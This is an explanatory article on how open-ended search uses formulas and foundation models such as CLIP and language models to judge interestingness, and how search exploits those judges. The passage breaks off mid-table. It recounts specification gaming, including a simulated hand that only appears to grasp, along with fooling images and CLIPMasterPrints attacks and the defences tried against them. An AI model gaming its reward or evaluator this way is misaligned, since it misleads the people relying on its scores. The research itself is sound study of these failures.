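# Foundation-model judgments of interestingness in open-ended search, and whether search can exploit them

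## Why search without a goal still needs a judge

Open-ended search is a branch of machine learning and artificial life research that studies search processes meant to keep producing new and worthwhile results without a final goal. An ordinary search algorithm, by contrast, stops when it reaches a target, such as the fastest robot or the shortest route. Researchers usually take biological evolution and human technology as their models, since both have kept producing new forms although nobody set them a target.

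A search program without a goal still has to choose which results to keep and build on, because it generates far more than it can follow up. Early programs made that choice with formulas for novelty, surprise or learning speed. Since 2023 several research groups have used foundation models as the judge. These are large neural networks trained on broad human-made data, such as text or captioned pictures, and reused for many tasks. The model's output determines which tasks, texts or simulated creatures are interesting enough to keep. "Interesting" here means novel and worthwhile to a human observer, which is a stricter requirement than being new or learnable.

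In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) formally defined open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system produce a series of artifacts and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. The system is novel if, however much the observer has seen by a given moment, less predictable artifacts always lie further ahead. It is learnable if seeing a longer history always makes a future artifact easier to predict. A system that meets both conditions is open-ended for that observer but may not be for others. In their example of a machine that designs aircraft, a mouse could learn nothing from the designs, an alien with vast aerospace knowledge would find nothing new in them, and a human engineering student would find them both new and learnable.

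Interestingness enters their definition only implicitly, through the observer's loss function, which measures how bad a prediction was. Someone still has to supply this function, and it determines which features of an artifact count.

### Novelty search

Much of the current work descends from novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that Lehman and Stanley (2011) set out in full in *Abandoning Objectives*. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. In most such algorithms, "better" means closer to an objective, as measured by a fitness function. Lehman and Stanley argued that the fitness function itself often leads the search into a dead end. They compared this to a Chinese finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart fails and escape begins with pushing them together. In problems of this kind, which they called deceptive,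 the route to the solution passes through candidates that score badly, so a search that discards those candidates never takes it.

Novelty search throws out the fitness function and ranks candidates by how much their behaviour differs from what came before. The designer picks a description of behaviour, for instance the spot where a robot ends up, and a way to measure the distance between two such descriptions. The novelty ρ of a candidate x is then its average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

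ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

The neighbours μ₁ to μₖ come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates whose novelty passed a threshold when they appeared. A large average distance means that x is in a region the search has rarely visited. Because the archive keeps novel candidates, later repeats of their behaviour score lower. Researchers choose k by experiment. The original maze experiments used 15, and *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) again found 15 best on medium and hard mazes, but 10 better on an extremely hard one.

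Lehman and Stanley illustrated the idea with a two-legged robot. At first the robot always falls over, and the formula rewards it for falling in a new way. Once the search has used up the few ways to fall, the robot can score only by staying upright for a while, and eventually by walking.

The main test used a simulated robot with a fixed time to get through a maze whose dead ends lie close to the goal. Fitness was the robot's closeness to the goal when time ran out. Novelty was based on the squared distance between end positions, and every other setting was the same. On an easier maze, both methods succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average and fitness-based search needed 56,334. On the hard maze, the methods' results differed, as the table shows. The table also includes two variations that are relevant later.

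| Hard maze | What the search selected on | Runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Novelty of the end position | 39 of 40 |
| Closed | Closeness to the goal | 3 of 40 |
| Closed | Nothing (random selection) | 4 of 40 |
| Closed | Novelty of the fitness value | 11 of 40 |
| Two outer walls removed | Novelty of the end position | 5 of 100 |
| Two outer walls removed | Closeness to the goal | 2 of 100 |

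Aiming at the goal did no better than selecting at random. The deceptive maze is still a standard test, and *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) treats it as a representative benchmark. But the original result does not prove that objectives themselves are the problem. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) kept the objective in the maze domain and split it into many smaller ones, for example one for each region of the maze. The program chose parents by lexicase selection, which checks candidates against the objectives one at a time in random order. With 16 or 64 objectives, this beat MAP-Elites, a widely used diversity method. The poor result in the original experiment may therefore be partly due to reducing a robot's whole performance to a single number.

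### Novelty needs a measure of difference

The novelty formula depends on a distance function, which contains a decision about which differences matter. Lehman and Stanley were clear that a designer has to fit this function to the problem, and they tried several. Recording the robot's position 200 times along its path, instead of only its last position, made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into a grid of 16 squares, and treating all robots in one square as identical, made the search about three times slower, but it still worked. Describing each robot only by its fitness value made two robots in opposite parts of the maze count as the same if they were equally far from the goal, and the success rate fell to 11 runs in 40.

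The results for the open maze show a more basic weakness. With two outer walls removed, robots could wander off into empty space. Each slightly different direction led to an end position that no earlier robot had reached, so the formula scored it as novel, although none of these robots had learned anything about getting around walls. In the closed maze, it was the walls that prevented such endings, not the formula. The search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs there, but in only 5 of 100 in the open maze. Searching by fitness did just as poorly in the open maze, so returning to the objective did not solve the problem.

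### The noisy-screen problem

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, ran into a similar failure with a different approach. Their curiosity methods reward the agent for being surprised. The agent trains a model to predict what it will see next, and its reward is the prediction error, or more exactly −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. Familiar places become predictable and stop yielding reward, so the agent moves on.

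In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, and it worked surprisingly well. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the agents collected points because a half-broken wall is harder to predict than a fresh one, and they avoided losing because a lost game brings back the familiar opening. Burda and colleagues suspected that the reward worked partly because designers lay out their games so that progress brings new things to look at.

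The method breaks down when the world contains real randomness. If an outcome is random, even a perfect prediction model keeps making errors, and the average reward settles at the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The reward is then highest in the most random part of the environment. A standard thought experiment puts a television showing static in the agent's path. Burda and colleagues built a version of this in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward in the farthest room, a television, and an extra action that changed the channel at random. The television slowed learning drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

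*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the noisy-TV problem and the method of rewarding prediction error to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. It also credits those papers with the first remedy, which was to reward only prediction errors that shrink over time. Static never becomes more predictable, so in principle it produces no reward. However, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which proposes a new reward based on learning progress, still describes robust exploration near noisy TVs as an open problem.

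*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares how the screen affects a goal-directed method and an agent that receives a standard novelty bonus. The novelty-rewarded agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the screen, and kept going back after it had found the goal. But its success rate fell by only about 11 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the goal-directed method, so the effect of the screen was mostly wasted time.

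### MAP-Elites

If a search for novelty alone fills up with trivial variety, one response is to demand quality as well. Quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions that differ along chosen dimensions. Its standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, described in detail. The user supplies a measure of performance and a few features of interest. For robot designs, performance might be speed, and the features height and weight. The program cuts each feature into ranges, which produces a grid of cells such as "tall and light" or "short and heavy", and each cell holds the best design found so far for that combination. After starting from some random designs, the program repeats four steps:

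1. Pick a parent at random from the occupied cells.
2. Mutate it, which means copying it with random changes. The program may also combine two parents.
3. Score the offspring. Its features determine which cell it belongs to, and its performance determines how good it is.
4. Replace the occupant of that cell if the offspring performs better, or move the offspring in if the cell is empty.

Designs compete only within a cell, so a fast, light robot cannot displace a slower, heavy one. From data they presented as preliminary, Mouret and Clune reported that the method's best design is often better than those found by searches aimed at a single optimum, partly because a design that evolved in one cell can be a good starting point for a distant one.

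The grid also limits the trivial novelty that ruined the search in the open maze, because a slightly different design usually lands in an occupied cell and has to outperform the occupant to stay. But the user now has to define both the features and the performance measure. This is easy for height and speed. It is much harder for a poem or a simulated organism, because people can recognise quality in these but have no formula for it.

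### Specification gaming and Goodhart's law

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. The specification of a search is whatever the search actually selects on, whether a formula, a reward or a judge's output. In one of the paper's examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down. The wandering robots and the channel-changing agents fit the same description, because each scored well on what the designers had written.

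Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment in the specification, and the maze experiment supports this. When Lehman and Stanley removed two walls, the results got much worse even though the novelty formula stayed the same. Krakovna and colleagues also warned that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one misses. This is the effect of optimisation pressure. A search puts more pressure on a score when it tries more candidates and can shape them more freely.

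Learning the specification from people does not remove the problem. In another of their cases, human evaluators watched a simulated hand through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

This is closely related to Goodhart's law in economics. The popular wording comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart's original remark, in 1975, was about monetary policy. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that central banks in several countries had adopted monetary measures as targets, and that in most cases the measure's relationship with inflation then broke down.

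*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the regressional case, the measure is only partly correlated with the goal, so the top scorers owe some of their score to error. In the extremal case, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. In the causal case, someone raises the measure in a way that does not affect the goal, and in the adversarial case, another party games the measure. The extremal case is the most awkward for open-ended search, because mild optimisation may not reveal the problem and a search that runs indefinitely will eventually optimise strongly.

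*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses a simple model to work out how badly optimising a measure can go wrong. In the model, the measure is M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. The paper represents optimisation by keeping only the cases where M exceeds a threshold m, then raising m.

Suppose first that G and ξ both follow bell curves and that G varies more than ξ. The expected value of the goal then keeps growing with the threshold:

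E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the true goal rises by about 0.8 for every unit of score. But the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates shrinks towards zero, so the score no longer shows which of them is best, though all of them are good. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form.

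In the second model, very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, and they tend to occur where the true value is low. Raising the threshold then selects almost entirely for error, and the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum, which is the strong form. A weak form lies between the two, where the goal stays below its maximum no matter how high the score rises.

How strongly Goodhart's law applies therefore depends largely on whether the measure enormously overrates some candidates and whether the search can reach them. The open maze had an unlimited number of such candidates just outside its walls.

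### Foundation models and CLIP

Foundation models made it possible to score things without writing a formula. For images, the most widely used in this field has been OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. To cover a wide range of subjects, they gathered pairs using 500,000 search terms and took at most 20,000 pairs for each.

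CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in an abstract space, and a text encoder does the same for text. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

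Training uses batches of N image-caption pairs. If a batch contains captioned photographs of a dog, a bridge and a cake, there are nine ways to match a photograph with a caption, and three of them are right. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of those three and lower it for the other six. A batch of N pairs has N correct matches and N² − N mismatches. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion mismatches in each batch. They first tried a network that predicted the exact words of each caption, but dropped it because it learned much more slowly.

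CLIP can sort pictures into categories it was not trained to recognise. A user embeds the category names and assigns each picture to the name with the nearest embedding. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an established network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

Novelty search can use CLIP's similarity between two images in place of a distance function, and MAP-Elites can use its similarity between an image and a sentence in place of a performance measure. A designer who wants a search to produce something that looks like a jellyfish no longer has to define a jellyfish. But CLIP was trained only to match text with images, so a high score between an image and a sentence means that, as far as the encoders register, the image resembles pictures that appear online with similar words.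 If the embeddings also reflect what people find interesting, that is a by-product of this training.

### The proposal of 2023

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) proposed that this by-product is real and usable. People write constantly about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on enormous amounts of human writing should already have absorbed human notions of interestingness, and a designer can ask the model for its judgment. The proposal came from people who knew the older methods well. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley had invented novelty search, and Jeff Clune had co-written the paper on MAP-Elites. A year later, Hughes and colleagues stated as fact that foundation models capture human notions of interestingness, citing *OMNI*. The reasoning is plausible, but how closely a given model's judgments match people's has to be measured.

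A judge of this kind can have three roles in a search, and they differ in how much pressure they put on its output.

A judge used as a filter separates candidates worth pursuing from the rest. OMNI filters an agent's training tasks this way. If the language model labels a task boring, the program multiplies the task's chance of selection by 0.001. A candidate that far exceeds the threshold has no advantage over one that barely passes, so the filter puts little pressure on the search to move towards extreme cases.

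A judge used for ranking gives each candidate a score or picks the better of two, and the search keeps the winner. This ranking is the performance measure in the fourth step of MAP-Elites. A higher score always helps a candidate survive, so after many thousands of rounds the survivors are the candidates the judge rated highest, including any it overrated.

The judge's third role is to provide a reward for training. A learning agent's updates are meant to increase the judge's score, so training repeatedly shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever scores well, without waiting for a chance mutation. Prediction error had this role in the experiment with the noisy television.

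## Images evolved to satisfy image classifiers and CLIP

Researchers used trained networks to score the results of a search well before CLIP existed. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved pictures with MAP-Elites and used an image classifier's output as the measure of performance. For each picture, the classifier gave every category on a fixed list a confidence between 0 and 100 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues hoped to get recognisable pictures of those categories. They mostly got static and abstract patterns, many of which the classifier labelled with more than 99 per cent confidence. They called these fooling images.

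The classifiers are now of historical interest. One was a version of AlexNet, a 2012 design, trained on 1.3 million photographs in the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Its first guess was wrong for 42.6 per cent of test photographs. The other was LeNet, a classifier of handwritten digits trained on the 60,000 images in MNIST. It got fewer than 1 in 100 digits wrong.

### Two ways to encode an image

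The MAP-Elites grid had one cell for each category, and a new image replaced the champion in every cell where the classifier gave it higher confidence. A pattern that began with low confidence as a starfish could therefore evolve into the champion for baseball.

Nguyen and colleagues ran this search with two encodings. An encoding is the form in which the program stores an image, and it determines what a mutation can change.

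The direct encoding stored every pixel separately. A 256 × 256 colour image needed three numbers per pixel, or 196,608 in all. The numbers started as random noise, and each initially had a 10 per cent chance of mutating in a given step.

The indirect encoding represented each image as a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which takes a pixel's position (x, y) and returns its colour. If the network passes x through a bell curve, the left half of the picture mirrors the right. If it passes y through a sine wave, the pattern repeats from top to bottom. Because one function produces the whole picture, a single mutation can alter all of it in an orderly way. CPPNs could produce recognisable pictures, since people had already bred them on Picbreeder, a website where users choose the images they like as parents for the next generation.

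| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence in the evolved images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

High-confidence images were harder to evolve for AlexNet than for LeNet, particularly with the direct encoding, which uses raw pixels. Even so, the direct encoding produced images that scored at least 99 per cent in 45 of the 1,000 categories. A typical CPPN pattern scored about as high as a correctly labelled photograph. AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7 per cent on the real test photographs it labelled correctly and 60.3 per cent on all 50,000.

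### What the patterns contained

The digit images looked nothing like handwriting. The directly encoded images looked like television static. The CPPN images were more orderly, but Nguyen and colleagues thought nobody would guess the category without being told. They supported this judgment with examples rather than a survey of viewers.

Many of the CPPN images begin to make sense once a viewer knows the label. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. The search had found features that distinguish a category from the other 999 and left out the rest of the object. It also tended to repeat those features. When the researchers removed some of the copies by hand, the network's confidence often fell a little, so the repetition had been raising the score. The researchers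 concluded that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features of objects rather than their overall structure.

Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, p(y | X), which amounts to drawing borders between categories. Real photographs of baseballs fill only a tiny part of the region on the baseball side of the border. The rest contains images unlike any photograph, and those far from the border can receive very high confidence. A model that also estimated p(X), the probability of encountering such an image at all, could discount its confidence in the strange ones. They could not test this idea because in 2014 no model of that kind could handle images as large and varied as ImageNet's.

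Many of the images also fooled networks other than the one they were evolved against. Two copies of the ImageNet classifier that differed only in their random starting values gave the same top label to 64.4 per cent of the images evolved against one of them. The overlap fell to about a fifth between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs. Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images against the average confidence of three different networks. After 4,000 generations the search had reached at least 90 per cent confidence in 231 categories, so using several networks made fooling harder but did not prevent it.

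### Retraining on the fooling images

To try to make the classifier harder to fool, Nguyen and colleagues added fooling images to the training data as a separate category, trained a new network on that data, and repeated the search using the new network's scores.

For digits, retraining on fooling images had little lasting effect. The researchers repeated the cycle until they had fifteen networks, by which time fooling images made up about a quarter of the training data. Median confidence in newly evolved images fell to 72.52 per cent for the fourth network and 76.13 per cent for the seventh, but it always recovered, and it was 99.15 per cent for the fifteenth.

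Retraining worked much better for ImageNet. The researchers added 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the size of an ordinary category, and the classifier's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. Without this imbalance, retraining did not prevent fooling.

The retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable CPPN pictures that people had bred on Picbreeder in the fooling category. It had learned to spot the general style of CPPN images, whether or not they showed anything. That is a reasonable defence for a classifier that only needs to handle photographs, but the network would be a poor judge for a search that generates images with CPPNs, because it rejected most of the pictures that people had liked enough to breed.

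### Innovation Engines

In 2015 the same three researchers presented the Innovation Engine, which used nearly the same set-up for a different purpose. In *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, Lehman, Risi and Clune describe it as an evolutionary algorithm that collects diverse results, combined with a network that recognises novelty and rates its quality. The hope was for a system that would produce a stream of interesting artifacts in any domain and automate the choices that Picbreeder's users made by hand. The first version again evolved CPPN images with MAP-Elites, using the ImageNet categories as cells and a classifier's confidence as performance. Lehman and colleagues say that many of its images resembled creative depictions of real objects.

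A juried exhibition gave some outside support for calling the images creative. Nguyen and colleagues entered a selection of their fooling images in a student exhibition at the University of Wyoming, and the jury accepted them and gave them an award. It accepted 35.5 per cent of all submissions and gave awards to 21.3 per cent.

The same procedure can support both descriptions because viewers are asked different questions. Someone asked to name an unlabelled pattern of red stitches will probably fail, which makes the classifier's 99 per cent confidence look like an error. Someone who sees the same pattern under the title "Baseball" may find it a witty reduction of the object to its most distinctive feature. A run also leaves up to 1,000 champions, and some of them, such as the matchstick and the sunglasses, do resemble their category, so a gallery can show these while a paper about errors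 shows the failures. The classifier's confidence is high for both groups, so a person still has to go through the results to tell them apart.

Science Gallery Dublin's *The Innovation Engine* presents a 2015 installation, which the artist Frederik De Wilde made with Clune and Nguyen, as a study of computers' failure to simulate the human mind.

Lehman and colleagues tested the creative interpretation with viewers. They evolved three-dimensional objects, rendered each from six angles, and multiplied the classifier's six confidence scores, so an object scored well only if confidence was high from every angle. The longest runs evaluated 2.5 million objects and took about three weeks on a gaming laptop. In the more successful run, 18.2 per cent of the cells reached an average confidence above 85 per cent.

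Twenty-three people then answered 20 questions, each time ranking three evolved objects by their resemblance to a named category: one with a confidence above 95 per cent, one with a confidence near 20 per cent, and one evolved for an unrelated category. They ranked both of the first two significantly above the unrelated object, which did not come first in any question.

This is evidence that the scores carried information about what people see. But it does not imply that people would have recognised the objects unprompted, because the viewers knew the category and the alternatives included an object that was not meant to look like it. The questions also came only from categories in which evolution had succeeded.

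Some ways of raising the classifier's confidence also had little to do with an object's shape. Letting the background colour evolve increased the scores significantly. Lehman and colleagues allowed this because a classifier whose training images nearly always show fish in water may need a blue background to recognise one. Several high-scoring objects, including the banana and the matchstick, consisted of multiple copies of the same thing. When the team had five objects 3D-printed and photographed, the classifier's top label matched the intended one only for the starfish, and it labelled the hammerhead shark a hammer.

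Lehman and colleagues acknowledged another limit, that the system has a fixed notion of what is interesting and why. That notion comes from the list of categories. Clune told Vice, in *How Automating Evolution Could Give Machines Imaginations*, that a real breakthrough would need unsupervised learning, in which a network finds patterns in data without labels.

Other work in evolutionary art deliberately sets the search against the judge. *Breaking the Mould* (2020) trains networks to tell its own pictures from those of famous artists, evolves images that the networks fail to recognise, and adapts the networks as it goes. LeNet never became immune to the search in fifteen rounds. That is a problem for anyone who wants a reliable judge, but it is useful for producing a steady supply of new styles, as long as someone else decides whether the styles are any good.

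### Drawings that write out the prompt

CLIP removed the fixed list of categories, because it can compare an image with any sentence. It also gave the search a new way to score. Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021), in *CLIPDraw*, describe a program that makes drawings from a text prompt, using an already trained CLIP model as the judge. A drawing consists of curved strokes, each with a position, thickness, colour and transparency. The program starts with random strokes and repeats a short cycle:

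1. Turn the strokes into an ordinary image.
2. Make several copies of the image, each with a random change of perspective and a random crop.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between each copy and the prompt.
4. Adjust all the strokes slightly in the direction that raises the total similarity.

The last step is gradient descent, which calculates how to change each stroke to improve the score. A typical run in the comparison of methods used 256 strokes, eight copies and 250 cycles.

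Many of the drawings contain writing. In the drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie", letters resembling "Yeti" appear in a corner. The drawing for "Third Eye" has the words "third" and "eye" scattered across it, and the one for "Hashtag" repeats the word many times. Frans and colleagues chose most of their examples to illustrate particular behaviours and did not count how often writing appeared, so the examples show that the exploit exists but not how common it is.

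They presented the writing as one of the program's creative ways of matching a prompt, which recalls the two readings of the evolved images. In CLIP's training data, a picture that contains a word probably often has the same word in its caption, so in that sense the written word is a correct match. It is a failure only if the user wanted a picture of a yeti, and the similarity score does not specify that.

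Text added to a picture can also pull CLIP's answer towards the written word, even when the original object stays in full view. Several groups attacked CLIP this way in 2021, including Goh and colleagues. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) lists Goh and colleagues' work among the earlier attacks. People had to devise these attacks and add the text themselves, whereas CLIPDraw's search arrived at writing just by following the score.

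The user can add a negative prompt, a phrase that the drawing should not match. When Frans and colleagues added "Words and text" as a negative prompt for "Hashtag", with about a third of the main prompt's weight, the new drawing had fewer words and a set of faces like those on social media. But negative prompts often had a negligible effect, and the team could not find a general one, such as "a low-quality drawing", that consistently improved the results.

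The random crops and changes of perspective in the second step matter more. Without them, the drawings scored high but looked like nonsense. A recognisable shape keeps its score when the view shifts slightly, unlike a pattern that depends on an exact arrangement of strokes. Drawing with strokes also helps. When Frans and colleagues let the program adjust individual pixels instead, it produced interesting textures but failed to put together colours and shapes. Nguyen and colleagues had seen something similar when they used gradients to optimise images for AlexNet. Plain optimisation reached 99.99 per cent confidence with mostly unrecognisable images, and penalties favouring smoother or simpler images made the results easier to recognise at slightly lower confidence.

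### One image for many prompts

CLIP's scores are in one respect easier to exploit than a classifier's. A classifier's confidences must add up to 100 per cent, so an image that scores 99 per cent as a starfish cannot also score 99 per cent as a baseball. CLIP's cosine similarities have no such constraint, so one image could score high with a great many sentences.

Freiberger and colleagues searched for images of exactly this kind, which they named CLIPMasterPrints. Their search maximised the lowest of an image's scores:

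F(x) = min[s(x, c₁), s(x, c₂), …, s(x, cₙ)]

Here x is the image, c₁ to cₙ are the captions, and s is CLIP's cosine similarity between an image and a caption. Because the score is the minimum similarity, an image must match every caption to score well. An image with a similarity of 0.5 to nine captions and 0.1 to the tenth would score 0.1.

CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings stay somewhat apart, a known quirk called the modality gap. As a result, even a photograph and a fitting caption usually have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, although the theoretical maximum is 1. Freiberger and colleagues had reason to expect success because they suspected that this limit applies to natural images and that an unnatural one could get closer to the captions.

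They tested the idea on the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*. CLIP matched every painting with its own title, at similarities between 0.27 and 0.33. An image of random noise scored between 0.13 and 0.18, so being unnatural is not enough, and a search has to find the right unnatural image. The team tried three kinds of search:

- Free gradient search adjusted the pixels of a random image for 1,000 steps, using CLIP's internal weights.
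- Restricted gradient search also used the weights, but started from an existing picture and could change each pixel value by at most 15 on a scale of 0 to 255.
- Evolutionary search saw only the scores. It evolved the input to an image decoder, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture, and tried about 31 candidates in each of 18,000 rounds, or more than half a million images.

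They then repeated the experiment with 25 ImageNet categories and counted how many real test photographs in those categories scored lower than the single fooling image.

| Search | Similarity to the ten titles | Real photographs beaten, 25 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Real paintings, for comparison | 0.27–0.33 | – |
| Free gradient search | 0.54–0.55 | 99.92% |
| Restricted gradient search | 0.45–0.49 | 99.76% |
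| Evolutionary search | 0.32–0.38 | 97.92% |

The evolutionary result is the most relevant to open-ended search, which often has no access to the judge's weights. Evolution did worst of the three, but its one image still outscored nearly every real photograph. The restricted search produced an image that a person would take for an ordinary picture with odd surface patterns. It worked poorly when the team allowed changes of at most 10 per pixel.

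The images also scored well with captions the search had not used. On the other 975 ImageNet categories, they scored higher than 74 to 89 per cent of the real photographs on average. Freiberger and colleagues attributed this to the captions having related meanings. They also optimised images for half of the specific terms under "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" or "musical instrument", and the images scored only slightly lower on most of the remaining terms.

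The team tried three defences. One of the two more effective ones moved CLIP's image and text embeddings closer together to narrow the modality gap. The existing fooling images then beat no more than 3.2 per cent of the real photographs. But when the team ran the searches again on the modified model, the new images beat 63.2 per cent with free gradient search, 44.64 per cent with restricted search and 38.64 per cent with evolution. The defence made the attack much harder, but it is far weaker against a search that can adapt than the results for the old images suggest.

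The other defence was a separate network that detects fooling images. It was right 99.01 per cent of the time on test images from the same restricted gradient search as its training images, but it may be less accurate on images from a new search. In the digit experiment, LeNet also learned to recognise each batch of fooling images, and the next search found others.

The weakness extends beyond one version of CLIP. Freiberger and colleagues found that a CLIP model with an older type of image encoder was somewhat less vulnerable, but fooling images clearly outscored real photographs on two newer models, BLIP and SigLIP. These models date from 2021 to 2023, and all learned to match images with text in a similar way. The results do not show how vulnerable a current vision-language model is when it answers questions about an image in words.

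### Accuracy and resistance to search

A designer cannot tell from a judge's accuracy on a standard test how well it will resist search. In Nguyen and colleagues' retraining experiment, the first network and the retrained one both had an error rate of 42.6 per cent on the original ImageNet test photographs, but the median confidence that evolution could reach was 88.1 per cent with the first and 11.7 per cent with the retrained one. The fifteen digit networks all had error rates of about 1 per cent or less on real digits, and evolution still reached high confidence with all of them.

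Test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, and nobody picked them for their scores. A search makes its own images and keeps the ones that score highest, so it tends to find images that the judge overrates. A judge can therefore be accurate on natural images but wrong about the images a search selects, and testing it on natural images will not reveal those errors.

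## Stories and poems scored by language models: QDAIF

MAP-Elites needs a measure of quality and a set of features, and both are hard to define for a short story. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF), Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) keep the MAP-Elites grid but use language models to write new texts, score their quality and choose the cell each one belongs in.

"Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback" tests its method on short opinion pieces, stories and poems. The opinion pieces were about eating vegetables and other plant-based foods, and ranged from negative to positive. The stories were about a suspicious spy and a rich politician, and ranged from horror to romance, from a tragic to a happy ending, or along both dimensions at once. GPT-4 both wrote and judged the poems.

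### One story through one iteration

A language model with 13 billion parameters, from the German company Aleph Alpha, wrote the opinions and stories. A model with 70 billion parameters, which the team had trained further to follow instructions, judged them. Each search started from three hand-written examples, called seeds, and usually ran for 2,000 iterations, each producing one new text.

In one run, iteration 503 produced a story about a doll with scary red eyes that wants to kidnap a politician's baby. The politician looks at the doll closely, realises that it is a dangerous spy and calls the government. The iteration went as follows:

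1. The program picked three stories from the archive and put them in a prompt, each introduced as an example of a fantasy story about a suspicious spy and a rich politician.
2. The writer continued the pattern with a new story of up to 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The writer often borrows from the examples, and a red-eyed doll that was really a spy had already appeared in iteration 59.
3. The judge received the story with an instruction to answer "yes" if it was a high-quality short story about these two characters, and otherwise "no". The instruction asked for good flow and an interesting plot, and ruled out repeated sentences, titles and web addresses. The story scored 0.731.
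4. The judge then had to say whether the genre was horror or romance. On a scale from 0 for horror to 1 for romance, the story came out at 0.009, which put it in the second of 20 cells, counting from the horror end.
5. The program compared the score of 0.731 with that of the story already in the cell, and kept the new one only if it scored higher or the cell was empty.

A plain "yes" or "no" would allow only two grades. The program therefore used the probabilities that the model gave to the two words. The published scores fit a simple formula:

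q = p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)]

A score of 0.731 means that the model gave "yes" 2.7 times the probability of "no". At 0.995, "yes" is about 200 times as probable. The score therefore measures how confident the judge is that a story deserves a "yes", not how good the story is. A competent story and a brilliant one may both deserve a confident "yes", but the search will still replace a story scoring 0.991 with one scoring 0.998.

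A text's position on the diversity axis also comes from a probability, but a story with a 99 per cent probability of being a romance is not necessarily more romantic than one with 90 per cent. Bradley and colleagues compensated by making the cells narrower towards both ends of the axis. This spread the texts more evenly and raised the scores for opinions. Cells of equal width scored better for story genres, although the team thought the uneven cells captured more striking stories.

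### Ratings by the model and by people

The usual measure of success in this field is the QD score, which adds up the quality scores of the best text in every cell. QDAIF's QD score was significantly higher than those of four simpler methods on both opinions and stories. But the model that guided the search also gave the texts their quality scores, so any text it overrated would raise the QD score too.

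The team therefore ran a human study covering 28 experiments, with five texts from each. Two people independently assessed every text, giving 280 annotations. The six annotators were co-authors and selected colleagues, but they did not know which method had produced which text. They rated quality from 1 to 5, considering flow, plot, repetition and fit to the topic, and assigned each text to one end of the diversity axis or to a neutral category.

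When classifying texts, the judge agreed with a human annotator 73 per cent of the time, as often as two annotators agreed with each other. When both annotators chose the same category, the judge matched them in 82 per cent of cases, and in 95 per cent if that category was not neutral.

Quality is more complicated. The table shows the average human ratings of the five methods, all of which started from the same seeds.

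| Method | How it chooses the examples in its prompt | Opinions | Story genre | Story ending | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Always the three seeds, in the same order | 5.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.13 |
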